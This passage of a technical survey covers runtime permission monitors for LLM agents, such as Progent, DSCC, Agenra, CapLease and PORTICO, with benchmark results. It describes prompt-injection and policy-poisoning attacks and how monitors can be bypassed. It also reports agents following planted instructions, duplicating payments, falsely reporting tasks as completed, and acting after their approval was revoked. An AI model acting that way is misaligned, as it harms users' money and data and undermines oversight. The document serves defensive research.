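Progent's developers tested it mainly with an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. They used two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, while ASB (Agent Security Bench) has ten other scenarios. In the main tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user.

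| Benchmark | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with Progent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools for the task. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too. On AgentDojo, the developers left out two attacks that only steer the agent to a different legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop an agent from choosing poorly among allowed options.

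They also compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Updates that take effect | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates disabled | None | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Narrowings only | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | All | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | Narrowings, and expansions that a person accepts | 0% |

The initial policy alone provided most of the protection. Accepting every update was still safer than accepting none, probably because only 6% of updates expanded the agent's permissions and most of the rest reduced them. For the manual approval figure, the developers assumed a very good reviewer who would never let the agent send money to just anyone and would reject any malicious recipient. Real users may do worse, especially when they are in a hurry.

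Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. They treat this as a single result from a weak model and one attack template. They are cautious because of twelve earlier defences that relied on the model itself or on detectors. Most of these had looked close to perfect on fixed sets of attacks, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Progent's solver is probably harder to manipulate than a detector, but an attacker can still target the model that drafts the policies or the person who approves them.

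Progent's effect on ordinary work varies between tests. Its developers found little loss on AgentDojo, but in Wang and colleagues' retail tests, agents with Progent safely completed fewer tasks than agents with written instructions alone.

### Harmful combinations of allowed tools

Narrowing a policy doesn't allow any call that the old policy blocked. If the monitor judges each call separately, narrowing doesn't allow any new sequences of calls either. But the narrower policy can still be unsafe, because it can leave in place harmful sequences that the old one allowed. For example, if the accounts agent is restricted to reading the supplier list and sending e-mail, it can no longer prepare payments, but it can still e-mail the list to a stranger.

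*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states formally that no list of allowed calls can, in general, prevent forbidden sequences of individually permitted calls. Suppose a company permits action a and action b on their own, but forbids b after a. A monitor that checks only the current action against a fixed list has to allow both, so it also allows b after a. To block that sequence, it needs a record of earlier actions. This record makes policies harder to compare, because A(P), the set of calls that policy P allows, may then change from call to call. This happens, for example, with limited-use permissions and with any rule in *Agenra* that refers to earlier calls.

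Harmful combinations of tools appear to be common. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications by Wu and colleagues. Of the 365 vulnerabilities confirmed in that test, 302 required more than one tool.

Schneider and colleagues propose the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which checks the tools an agent wants to use together before the session starts. Each tool has its own policy, and DSCC combines them by taking the strictest value of each part:

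| Part of the policy | Value for the whole session |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitivity of the data (public, internal, confidential or restricted) | The highest level of any tool |
| Ban on sending data outside | Applies if any tool has it |
| Each security control (allow, restrict or deny) | The strictest setting of any tool |
| Permitted parts of the network | Only those that all the tools share |
| Maximum length of the session | The shortest limit of any tool |

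DSCC then rejects the session if the combination breaks a rule. For example, a session with confidential data may not include any tool that sends data outside the organisation. Checking tools only in pairs would miss some conflicts. If three tools may run in network zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

In DSCC's default "clearance" mode, every tool must also be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. The alternative "taint" mode drops this requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that would send it outside. Schneider and colleagues tried every pair and every group of three from 16 policies covering 32 tools.

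| Combination | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages mainly reflect how the 16 policies were spread across the four levels of sensitivity. They didn't measure how many of the blocked combinations were dangerous or how many a company would need. The e-mail policy clashed with all 15 others in both modes, so an accounts agent working under these policies couldn't look up a supplier and then e-mail them.

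Schneider and colleagues reply that a company can notice and correct an unnecessary block but can't take back leaked data. DSCC also reports which policy caused a block, so the policy's owner can refine it. A company can also split a long task into shorter sessions, but as with Noyan's per-task permissions, this helps only if the agent keeps no sensitive data between sessions.

A second check runs during the session and tracks the most sensitive data the agent has actually read. In one example, an agent reads public documents and then queries confidential employee salaries. When it tries to upload a file to the cloud, DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session. According to the catalogue's labels, this session combined a confidential database tool with an outbound one, so the first check should have rejected it before it began. The example therefore illustrates the second check on its own.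 Schneider and colleagues demonstrated this check in only three scenarios.

Adding a tool to a session can never relax DSCC's combined policy, because the strictest value always applies, but removing a tool can. If the company takes away the database tool, DSCC may accept a session with cloud uploads that it used to reject. This is safe for an agent that starts with no data, but an agent that still has the salaries in its notes could leak them through an upload, because DSCC treats the agent's initial data as public unless someone supplies a higher starting level.

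Other systems examine where data goes. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may query a database and may update a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but may not update the project after querying the database, because records could leave the company. *FAVA* (2026) uses a solver to look for forbidden paths through a graph of data flows, and returns the path if it finds one. The search can therefore find harmful chains of calls as well as single bad calls, provided that the graph includes every relevant flow.

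### When the same name comes to mean something else

A solver compares the policies' rules on a tool's name and arguments. If the tool behind the name changes, the policy stays the same, so the solver finds no difference.

Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a supplier maliciously changes a tool after a user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". After approval, its supplier alters it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the files it finds, but keeps the name and version number. *MCP-38* (2026) reports that current programs using the Model Context Protocol don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

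Tools can also change without malice. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began giving different answers, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers should change. In a simulated rug pull, testing tools again before use reduced corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The same method rejected only three of seven real changes, partly because it had just one test call for some of the tools.

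A company could cancel its approval whenever anything about a tool or agent changes. The strictest version compares an exact fingerprint of the agent's state. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) notes that this detects every change but also rejects many harmless ones. The paper also discusses agents that change while their policy stays the same, which comparing policies would not reveal.

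Changing a mailing list can also widen access without changing the policy. Suppose the accounts agent may send supplier data to the list "payments-team". If someone adds an outside contractor to the list, the contractor will receive the data too. *Cedar* describes a similar case in a to-do-list application, where Andrew shares a list with a team of interns and an existing policy then lets Aaron, one of the interns, read it. Cedar's solver compares two policies using the same membership data for both, so it can't detect a change in that data. The company therefore has to check changes to important groups as carefully as changes to policies.

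A policy's restrictions can also be lost before they reach the service that carries out the action. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a policy limits an agent's e-mails to certain recipients and content, but the system issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the credential but enforces neither limit. The survey suggests "effect contracts", which would state what data a tool may access, where it may send it and what it may change. A solver could then compare these details too, but someone would still have to verify that the tool keeps to its contract.

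### Mistaken approvals and harmful restrictions

Progent's guarantee restarts after every approval. If a user approves access to an attacker's address, later narrowing may leave that access in place, and several small approvals can add up to a large expansion. The Progent paper accepts that user mistakes can defeat the guarantee, but points to its main results, which came from a simulated user who approved everything. Three attacks on the update process, including hidden text asking the model to allow all tools, raised attack success only slightly.

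A fixed limit would reduce the harm further. Progent lets an organisation write general policies that take priority over those the model generates. If a general policy forbids payments to new accounts, approving a generated policy can't permit them. General "allow" rules take priority too, so a generated policy can't withdraw what they permit. In the AgentDojo tests, these rules covered non-sensitive tools for reading data, so the agent kept those tools whatever policy the model generated. Even when a narrower policy ends an agent's access to a file, the agent's memory may still contain what it read there.

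An attacker may also want to narrow a policy. Because Progent applies narrower policies without requiring approval, a poisoned document could cause the policy model to remove a permission that the task needs. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies this kind of attack on systems that learn their policies from experience. It tests whether agents can still complete legitimate tasks after the poisoning, including five that involve managing members and invitations and four unrelated ones. It also tracks whether the harmful restriction persists as the system handles later, innocent tasks.

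Some permissions, such as the ability to cancel a payment, protect the company. If the accounts agent loses that permission, it can't stop a fraudulent payment it has already prepared, and restoring the permission counts as an expansion that someone has to approve.

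## Changing permissions that can be used only a limited number of times

A limited-use permission runs out after a set number of calls, so what an agent may do next depends on what it has already done. Two policies that contain such permissions can't be compared one call at a time, because that method assumes that using a permission leaves it unchanged. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues built limited-use credentials in 2007, for uses such as opening a door once or admitting someone to a concert. Their system uses linear logic, in which a proof uses up each assumption it relies on, so one ticket can't justify two entries. Agents already use similar permissions. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a purchase in ChatGPT produces a payment token that works once, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time.

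### Two deletions and two permissions

*Agenra* gives a small example in which widening a permission breaks a workflow. An agent has to delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its policy lists two permissions in this order:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

The monitor counts each call against the first permission on the list that covers it and still has a use left. Suppose the first permission allows one deletion of B, and the second allows only A to be deleted. If the agent deletes A and then B, the monitor counts these calls against the second permission and then the first. But if an administrator first widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up. The remaining permission covers only A, so the monitor blocks the agent from deleting B.

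| Calls, in order | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Allowed | Allowed |
| B | Allowed | Allowed |
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then B | Allowed | B refused |
| A, then A | Second call refused | Allowed |

A test that covers only single calls, as Progent's does, would show no difference between the two policies. A trial run that happened to delete B first would also succeed. Yet the change blocks a legitimate sequence of calls and allows a forbidden one. If the calls were payments, the agent could pay supplier A twice and then be unable to pay supplier B.

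One tool call can use several units of a limited permission. In *Agenra*, an e-mail to two recipients uses two units, even if both addresses are the same. The monitor keeps separate permission lists for the user and the application, and both must cover everything the call does. If either doesn't, the monitor releases the units it had reserved and refuses the call. Otherwise, it deducts the units before the tool runs and doesn't restore them if the tool fails.

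### Why no charging rule suits every sequence

If both deletions arrive in a single call, a monitor could avoid some of these losses by searching for an assignment that covers them both. It would still allow two deletions of A, and when the deletions arrive separately, it must count the first against a permission before the second is known.

This difficulty affects every rule that charges actions as they occur, as Barth and Mitchell (2006), in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, proved for music players that enforce licences. Each such rule allows some actions under one licence that it refuses under a more flexible one. Two permissions are enough to show why:

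- The first permission allows one deletion of A or B, and the second allows one deletion of A or C.
- The agent starts by deleting A. The monitor must charge one of the permissions without knowing whether B or C comes next.
- If it charges the first, it can't allow B afterwards. If it charges the second, it can't allow C.

The two permissions could cover either "A, then B" or "A, then C", but the monitor has to charge A to one of them before the agent attempts the next action. Suppose it charges A to the first permission. That permission is then used up, so the monitor refuses B. Under a stricter policy whose first permission covered only B, the monitor would have charged A to the second permission and then allowed B. Widening the first permission to include A therefore blocks "A, then B", which the stricter policy allowed. If the monitor instead charges A to the second permission, widening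 that permission from C alone to include A blocks "A, then C" for the same reason.

Barth and Mitchell describe two ways to avoid these losses. One restricts licences to a class for which some rule for assigning actions to rights never causes them. The other lets the player revise its record of which right it used for an earlier action. In the deletion example, the monitor could reassign the deletion of A to the second permission when the request to delete B arrives. This could complicate later revocations if two managers had each granted one of the permissions, because the record of whose permission the agent used would keep changing. *Agenra* keeps the fixed order and never reassigns an action to a different permission, but checks each proposed change to the policy.

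### Certifying a change before it takes effect

Let Adm(P) be the set of call sequences that policy P admits. A change from P to P′ preserves every workflow if

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′).

There may be too many sequences to compare individually, so *Agenra* uses a simulation. This is a relation between the usage counters of the old policy and those of the new one that meets two conditions:

- The starting counters are related.
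- Whenever two sets of counters are related and the old policy can charge a call, the new policy can charge it too, and the counters afterwards are again related.

If such a relation exists, the new policy allows every sequence, of any length, that the old one did. The reasoning is the same as for an inductive invariant, except that it tracks two policies in parallel.

For a raised quota, the relation requires each permission to have at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old. Suppose the old policy charges a call to the permission at position j. The new policy also has a use left there, so it charges either j or an earlier permission, k. If it charges j, both policies lose one use at that position. If it charges k, the old policy must have exhausted k, because otherwise it would have charged k too. The new policy can therefore lose a use at k and still have at least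 as many left as the old policy at every position.

No simulation exists for the widened deletion permission because, after the agent deletes A, the old policy still has a use left for deleting B and the new one doesn't.

Three kinds of change always have a simulation:

- raising a quota
- adding permissions at the end of the list, where the monitor uses them only if the earlier ones don't suffice
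- swapping neighbouring permissions when no call could match both

An administrator can combine these changes. Suppose a list has one use each of "A or B", "A or C" and "D". The administrator can move "D" to the front and give "A or B" a second use. The permissions "A or B" and "A or C" overlap, but they stay in the same order, so the change is safe for existing work.

Checking whether two permissions overlap is harder when one of them refers to a value the agent will find out later. For example, one permission might allow an e-mail to whatever address the staff directory gives for Alice, and another might allow an e-mail to a fixed address. These overlap if the directory returns that address, so the check has to cover every result the lookup could return.

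For other changes to policies with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a simulation, and a checker written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, tests both conditions, so the company doesn't have to trust the Python program. A change that fails the check may still preserve every workflow.

The central theorem is that, after a certified change, the monitor still admits every sequence of calls it admitted before. This assumes that each call finishes before the next begins, that the task is fresh, and that tools, scanners and human reviewers give the same results under both policies. The proof covers the Lean code, but not the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the tools.

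The fresh-task condition matters most for an organisation that changes permissions while agents are working. If an agent has already used up some of its permissions, the certificate doesn't cover switching that task to the new policy. The organisation could let running tasks finish under the old policy and apply the new one only to later tasks. That would suit a raised quota, but it would be a poor way to withdraw a dangerous permission, because running tasks would keep it until they finished.

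### Tests on invented and real changes

*Agenra* tested the method on 51 policy changes written for the purpose. The changes included all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy, as well as additions, removals and changes to quotas and resources. A separate program, with its own rules for matching and charging, searched every possible sequence and found that 21 of the changes preserved all workflows. The checker certified all 21 and none of the other 30. It certified 16 by their form and five by checking a proposed simulation.

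The developers also examined eight changes to the two-deletion policy in more detail. Six workflows had to keep working, and the agent could not be allowed to delete A twice, delete B twice or delete a third object, C.

| Change | Workflows kept, of 6 | Certified | Allows a forbidden sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | yes | no |
| Widen the B permission to A or B | 4 | no | yes |
| Add a second A permission at the end | 6 | yes | yes |
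| Remove the A permission | 1 | no | no |
| Raise the B quota | 6 | yes | yes |
| Widen the A permission to A or C | 6 | yes | yes |
| Add a C permission at the end | 6 | yes | yes |
| Reverse the two permissions | 6 | yes | no |

Four of the six certified changes allow something forbidden. A certificate only guarantees that old workflows still work, so the company needs a separate safety check.

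Testing a method on changes written by its own developers can expose errors in the software, and a certificate for any of the 30 harmful changes would have revealed one. But the theorem rules out such certificates if the code is correct, so their absence is only weak evidence that the method is useful. The 21 successes are better evidence because the theorem doesn't guarantee them. The method might not succeed as often on other companies' changes, since nearly half of the test set consists of reorderings of one small policy. The developers say they don't know how often real maintenance would produce changes the method can certify.

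They tested one real change. Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI, raised the number of free messages its agent accepts in a given period from five to ten (*Basic Agent free quota increased to 10 messages*). The checker certified this increase. With two chats to choose from, the new quota allows 2,047 sequences of messages, including all 63 that the old quota allowed. Both counts include the empty sequence. Dyad later raised the limit again, to 20 messages a day (*More free Basic Agent messages*). Dyad restores a message to the quota if it fails and resets the count after a time. The model does neither, so the result covers only successful messages within one period.

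Another test used an agent that removes the private fields from a report, looks up Alice's address and sends her the public version once. Raising the limit on lookups to two lets the agent check the address again but still send only one e-mail. Raising the limit on sending to two also preserves every existing workflow, but it lets the agent send a second e-mail if a reviewer approves it. A search of possible workflows found this second send. The search took less than a second for workflows of up to six events and about two and a half minutes for up to eight, so it is practical only for short tasks.

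In trials with running agents, the monitor stopped some attacks but didn't help the agents finish their work. Without a guard, an agent based on the Qwen model followed planted instructions and sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. *Agenra* and a simpler hand-written guard each reduced this to zero, but the agent completed the legitimate delivery in only five of 20 runs, with or without a guard. In a separate set of GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 even without a guard, although Haiku encountered only 12 of the 18 attacks.

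### When a used permission returns under a new name

To count uses, the system must also recognise when two requests concern the same permission. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has confirmed one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the bank's acknowledgement is lost, so the agent asks again. If the system records only that the first token has been used, it can issue a second token with a new identifier, and the user pays $1,000 even though each token was used only once.

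Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a request by running three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs with an uncertain outcome. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

Their system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each approval. It identifies the approval by the action and the user's confirmation, not by the token. A second request under the same confirmation returns the existing record, while a user who wants to make the same payment next month has to confirm it again. Each permitted use passes through three stages:

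1. **Issued.** The use is available.
2. **Prepared.** The system has reserved it for one call and given that call a fixed key. If several copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds.
3. **Committed.** The service has returned a receipt with the same key.

If the system crashes after the second stage, it resumes with the same key and doesn't issue another use. For an approval with b uses, Xu and colleagues prove that

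admitted uses ≤ issued uses ≤ b.

The number of real payments stays within b only if the bank also recognises the key and ignores repeats. Otherwise, the record can't prevent a second payment when the system retries after a crash.

CapLease allowed no excess payments in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the program, provided that the service ignored repeats. A plain record on a server, with the same stages but no special token, did equally well, so the protection comes from keeping the record and doesn't depend on the form of the token. In a comparison of 282 workflows, Progent, which checks whether a call is permitted but doesn't count uses across tokens, allowed all the reissued permissions.

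CapLease still has to recognise equivalent requests, such as the same payment with its details arranged differently. In a separate test, 13.9% of equivalent requests passed as new ones before Xu and colleagues added rules for each tool, which reduced this to 0.9%. The system also relies on correct descriptions of the tools. When Xu and colleagues mislabelled data-changing tools as read-only, 97% of the security test cases ended in unsafe execution.

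Handing work to another agent could also create extra uses. CapLease takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agents, splits budgets for tokens, tool calls and money the same way. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative amount.

### Retrying when the outcome is unknown

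Newer models repeat actions less often when they can check what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually looked up the result before trying again. The models were instructed to do everything exactly once, and most services offered a way to check. Those conditions may explain much of the gap between Li's figure and the repeat rate Xu and colleagues found.

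The same six models did much worse when the first request was delayed. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, which duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose a payment request times out, and the bank treats every request as new. The request may have been lost, or it may arrive after the agent has stopped waiting. Every check returns the same result in both cases until the delayed payment goes through. So an agent that resends the payment when the first request was lost will also resend it when the first request was only delayed, and will pay twice.

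A fixed key avoids this if the service carries out only one request per key. When every service in Li's tests accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or made up a new one for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". A new key has the same effect as a new token in the $500 transfer, so the system, not the model, should assign the key. People also can't rely on an agent to report the mistake, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

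A simple retry is dangerous without keys or similar protection. In five *UndoBench* (2026) workflows, retrying after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the action in all 400 trials.

A key doesn't show whether the agent still has permission to send the request. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, treat this separately from what happened to the first attempt. They tested four ways of recovering a refund, using scripted cases without a language model. The cases included lost acknowledgements, permission changes and services that didn't recognise repeated requests. LangGraph and Temporal, two widely used systems for resuming interrupted work, gave identical results.

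| Recovery method | Cases handled correctly, of 42 | Refunds correctly completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send again under the old approval | 30 | 15 |
| Check the current permission, then send again | 36 | 15 |
| Send again with the same key | 31 | 16 |
| Look up the first attempt and never send again | 42 | 21 |

Checking the permission prevented the agent from sending again after a revocation but still allowed six duplicate refunds. Using the same key prevented some duplicates but let the agent send requests it no longer had permission to make. In six cases, the last method left the outcome unresolved and kept the refund's single use reserved. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the recovery methods, the simulated service and the program that scored them, so the perfect score applies only to the cases they chose.

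Their design separates permission to look up a refund from permission to make one. An administrator who revokes an agent's payment permission should therefore leave some way to look up earlier payments, or nobody may be able to tell whether a reserved use was spent.

Organisations also have to decide whether a failed call counts as a use. If they count every attempt, as *Agenra* does, a harmless failure can leave the agent unable to finish its task. If they restore the use after every apparent failure, an agent whose first payment went through unnoticed can pay again. Holding the use in reserve until someone confirms whether the call succeeded avoids both errors, but this delays the work.

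### Keeping the count through restarts and new policies

If an agent's saved state includes the number of times it has used a permission, restoring an earlier state can bring back an old count. *ACRFence* (2026) deals with agents restored from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, which may contain credentials the agent has since used up. It proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call repeats an earlier action, the system returns the recorded result without repeating the action. If the call differs in substance, for instance in its recipient, the system blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. With a language model, developers don't have to write rules for every tool, but a mistaken comparison could let a duplicate through.

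Replacing a policy can reset the count of past uses even if nothing crashes. Suppose the accounts agent may prepare one payment for an invoice and has already done so. The company then generates a new policy in which the permission for that payment has a new identifier and a count of zero. The agent can prepare the payment again, although neither policy allows more than one. The policy generator therefore needs the record of past uses as well as the list of permissions, and it must match each new permission with the one it replaces. CapLease makes this easier because an approval's identity doesn't include the policy's version number, so installing a new version doesn't allow another use. The user has to confirm again before the agent can make a second payment.

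## Experiments with permissions that end during a task

An accurate record of permissions helps only if the system checks it at the right moment. Suppose the accounts agent reads an approval and then spends a minute preparing a request. If a manager withdraws the approval during that minute, the agent may still send the request. Several researchers ran controlled experiments on this problem in 2026, and the two most detailed sets are by the same author.

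### Between the check and the action

A time-of-check to time-of-use problem occurs when a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this problem in 66 simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks that each need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call depended on something an earlier call had read, such as a calendar, staying the same. In the Slack tasks, the average time between two such calls was 1.7 seconds. Combining the calls into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call.

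The gap grows when an agent waits for a human decision, which can take minutes. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) also found that pausing one action for approval doesn't always pause the others that the agent started in the same step.

A check has to come before the commit point, the last moment at which a system can still stop an action from taking effect. Khan places this point at the handover for delivery for an e-mail, and at the request that captures the money for a payment. A check made long before the commit point may be out of date by the time the action happens, so moving it closer helps. In *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that use web browsers, checking the page for changes immediately before each click or keystroke blocked every manipulation in the tests, but a small gap remained between the check and the action. To remove the gap, a system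 must make the check and the effect atomic, so that nothing can change between them. Databases do this with locks and transactions.

### Granting access for one part of a task

Coding agents often receive access for a whole task when they need it for only one step. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a reference monitor that ends such access when the step is over. Before the task begins, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what it may never do. Temporary access then goes through four stages:

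1. **Request.** The agent asks for access to a resource. It can only choose from the requests that the contract provides for.
2. **Grant.** If the request matches a rule, PORTICO creates a handle and offers it to the agent at the next step. The handle is a reference that only the monitor can interpret. It works for one task, one resource and one kind of effect, and only during one epoch, the period for which the grant is open.
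3. **Invoke.** The agent includes the handle in a tool call, and PORTICO checks it before the tool runs.
4. **Close.** When one of the listed events occurs, PORTICO ends the epoch. It removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any call that still uses it.

In the main example, an agent adds an optional timeout setting to a program. The agent starts in the file that defines the program's interface, but the setting also has to pass through a second file that handles serialization (converting data for storage or transmission).

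| Step | The agent | PORTICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Starts the task | Offers the interface file, its tests and the test command |
| 1 | Tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because no rule covers them |
| 2 | Requests the serialization file | Grants it and creates handles for reading and writing |
| 3 | Reads and edits the file | Allows both calls |
| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
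| 5 | Tries the old handle again | Refuses before anything happens |

The agent can't close, extend or reopen a grant by saying that it has or hasn't finished. PORTICO accepts events only from trusted sources, such as tests that the monitor itself launched or a decision by an authenticated person. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could cause the agent to say that it needed the file again.

PORTICO processes any closing events before it checks the next call, so a closed grant alone can't authorise a call. This is another inductive invariant, and it depends on every call passing through the monitor. If a grant closes after a call is permitted but before it takes effect, the monitor must check the handle again just before the effect, or revocation will stop only later calls. The experiments handled calls one at a time, so they didn't test this case.

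### The same system without revocation

To isolate the effect of ending grants, Santos-Grueiro built a copy of PORTICO that made the same grants at the same steps but never ended them.

| Action after the grant should have ended | Allowed by PORTICO | Allowed by the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes, fixed sequences of calls | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
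| Forbidden file, Git and network actions, scripted agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same kinds of action, chosen by the Qwen3-Coder 30B model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Both systems completed all ten tasks in the first test, so revocation didn't reduce task completion there. The difference in their results when an old handle was reused is unsurprising, since the copy lacks the one step that would have refused it. The tests confirm that the software works as designed, but they can't show how often an agent would reuse old access unprompted. In the Qwen tests, the set-up gave the model a handle and later a malicious instruction to reuse it. Each set of file, Git and network tests contains only two cases of each kind. Santos-Grueiro also treats repeated runs of a task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples.

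Another version rejected closed handles but kept showing the agent a broad menu of actions. It allowed none of the forbidden file, Git and network actions either, so the protection comes from rejecting the handles, not from hiding options. The evidence is mixed on whether hiding options reduces the agent's futile attempts. In one group of tasks, PORTICO blocked 67 attempts and the broad-menu version blocked 84, but in another PORTICO blocked 48 and the broad-menu version 39.

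In the main set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 87% of runs, compared with 97% under a fixed list of allowed tools. Without any temporary grants, it completed only 21%. PORTICO's shortfall was larger in a supplementary test on real Python projects, where it completed 31 of 42 cases and a version that never revoked grants completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no trusted way to renew it, and some models didn't request a new one. Better contracts could prevent some of these failures.

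In the main test on real projects, by contrast, the agent completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden action in every version, including one that gave it full access, so revocation had nothing to prevent.

### Five parts of a complete justification

PORTICO itself keeps the state that decides whether a grant is open. In a company, one service may hold the approvals and another the records that agents change, and either can change without the other. Suppose an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes the release's only approval. The release file hasn't changed, so a version check succeeds and the service publishes it.

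Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation for such cases. At the commit point, the system must have at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect. A justification has up to five parts, of which the first and fourth are compulsory:

| Part | What must be true at the commit point | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Approval 3 allows a status change on ticket 42 |
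| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Any work that had to come first is complete | A required review has finished |
| Binding | The request matches what the approver licensed | Same ticket, operation and content |
| Eligibility | The agent may still use this route | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the work |

The parts must all be valid together. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 when ticket 42 is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, making it version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

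| Justification | Is the approval live? | Does it rest on the current version? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval 3 | yes | no, version 7 |
| Approval 4 | no, revoked | yes, version 8 |
| Parts of both, pooled | yes, from approval 3 | yes, from approval 4 |

A monitor that checks the two facts separately finds a live approval and a current version, so it allows the change. Both facts are genuine, yet nobody's live approval covers the ticket as it now stands. If C is the set of available justifications, the faulty check requires

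for every part, some J in C in which that part is valid,

while commit-time authorisation requires

some J in C in which every part is valid.

To enforce this, each service signs its fact together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to. The monitor rejects any set of facts whose identifiers differ. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of pooling only in cases constructed for the purpose, so how often it occurs in practice is unknown.

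The rule also avoids needless refusals. If one approval has lapsed but a second manager's approval for the same change is complete and current, the change can go ahead.

### Making the check and the change together

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, selects a complete justification before the agent's request reaches the service that will make the change. This check is provisional, and the service checks again in the same transaction as the change, so permission can't be revoked between the second check and the change.

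This is harder when a different service holds the approvals, because one transaction can't easily cover both services. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation, which permits one exact change, once, within a short time. The other service uses up the reservation in the same transaction that makes the change. However, a reservation can remain usable after a revocation. In one test with a simulated clock, a reservation issued at tick 10 and valid until tick 12 still worked after a revocation at tick 11. If a reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is wrong by at most ε, the change happens at most τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. A company that needs revocation to take effect immediately must make reservations revocable or have both services coordinate on every change.

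Proofs in Lean show that when the service checks and acts in one step, no change takes effect without a complete justification. They also show that nobody can use a reservation twice. The proofs assume that every change passes through the check, that the services do not falsify the facts they issue, and that each justification has a unique identifier. They cover a model of the design, not the Python services that implement it.

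### Telling the agent about the change

A simpler remedy would be to tell the agent that its permission has ended. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. During each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received either no signal, a plain notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change when the service itself didn't check authority.

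| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
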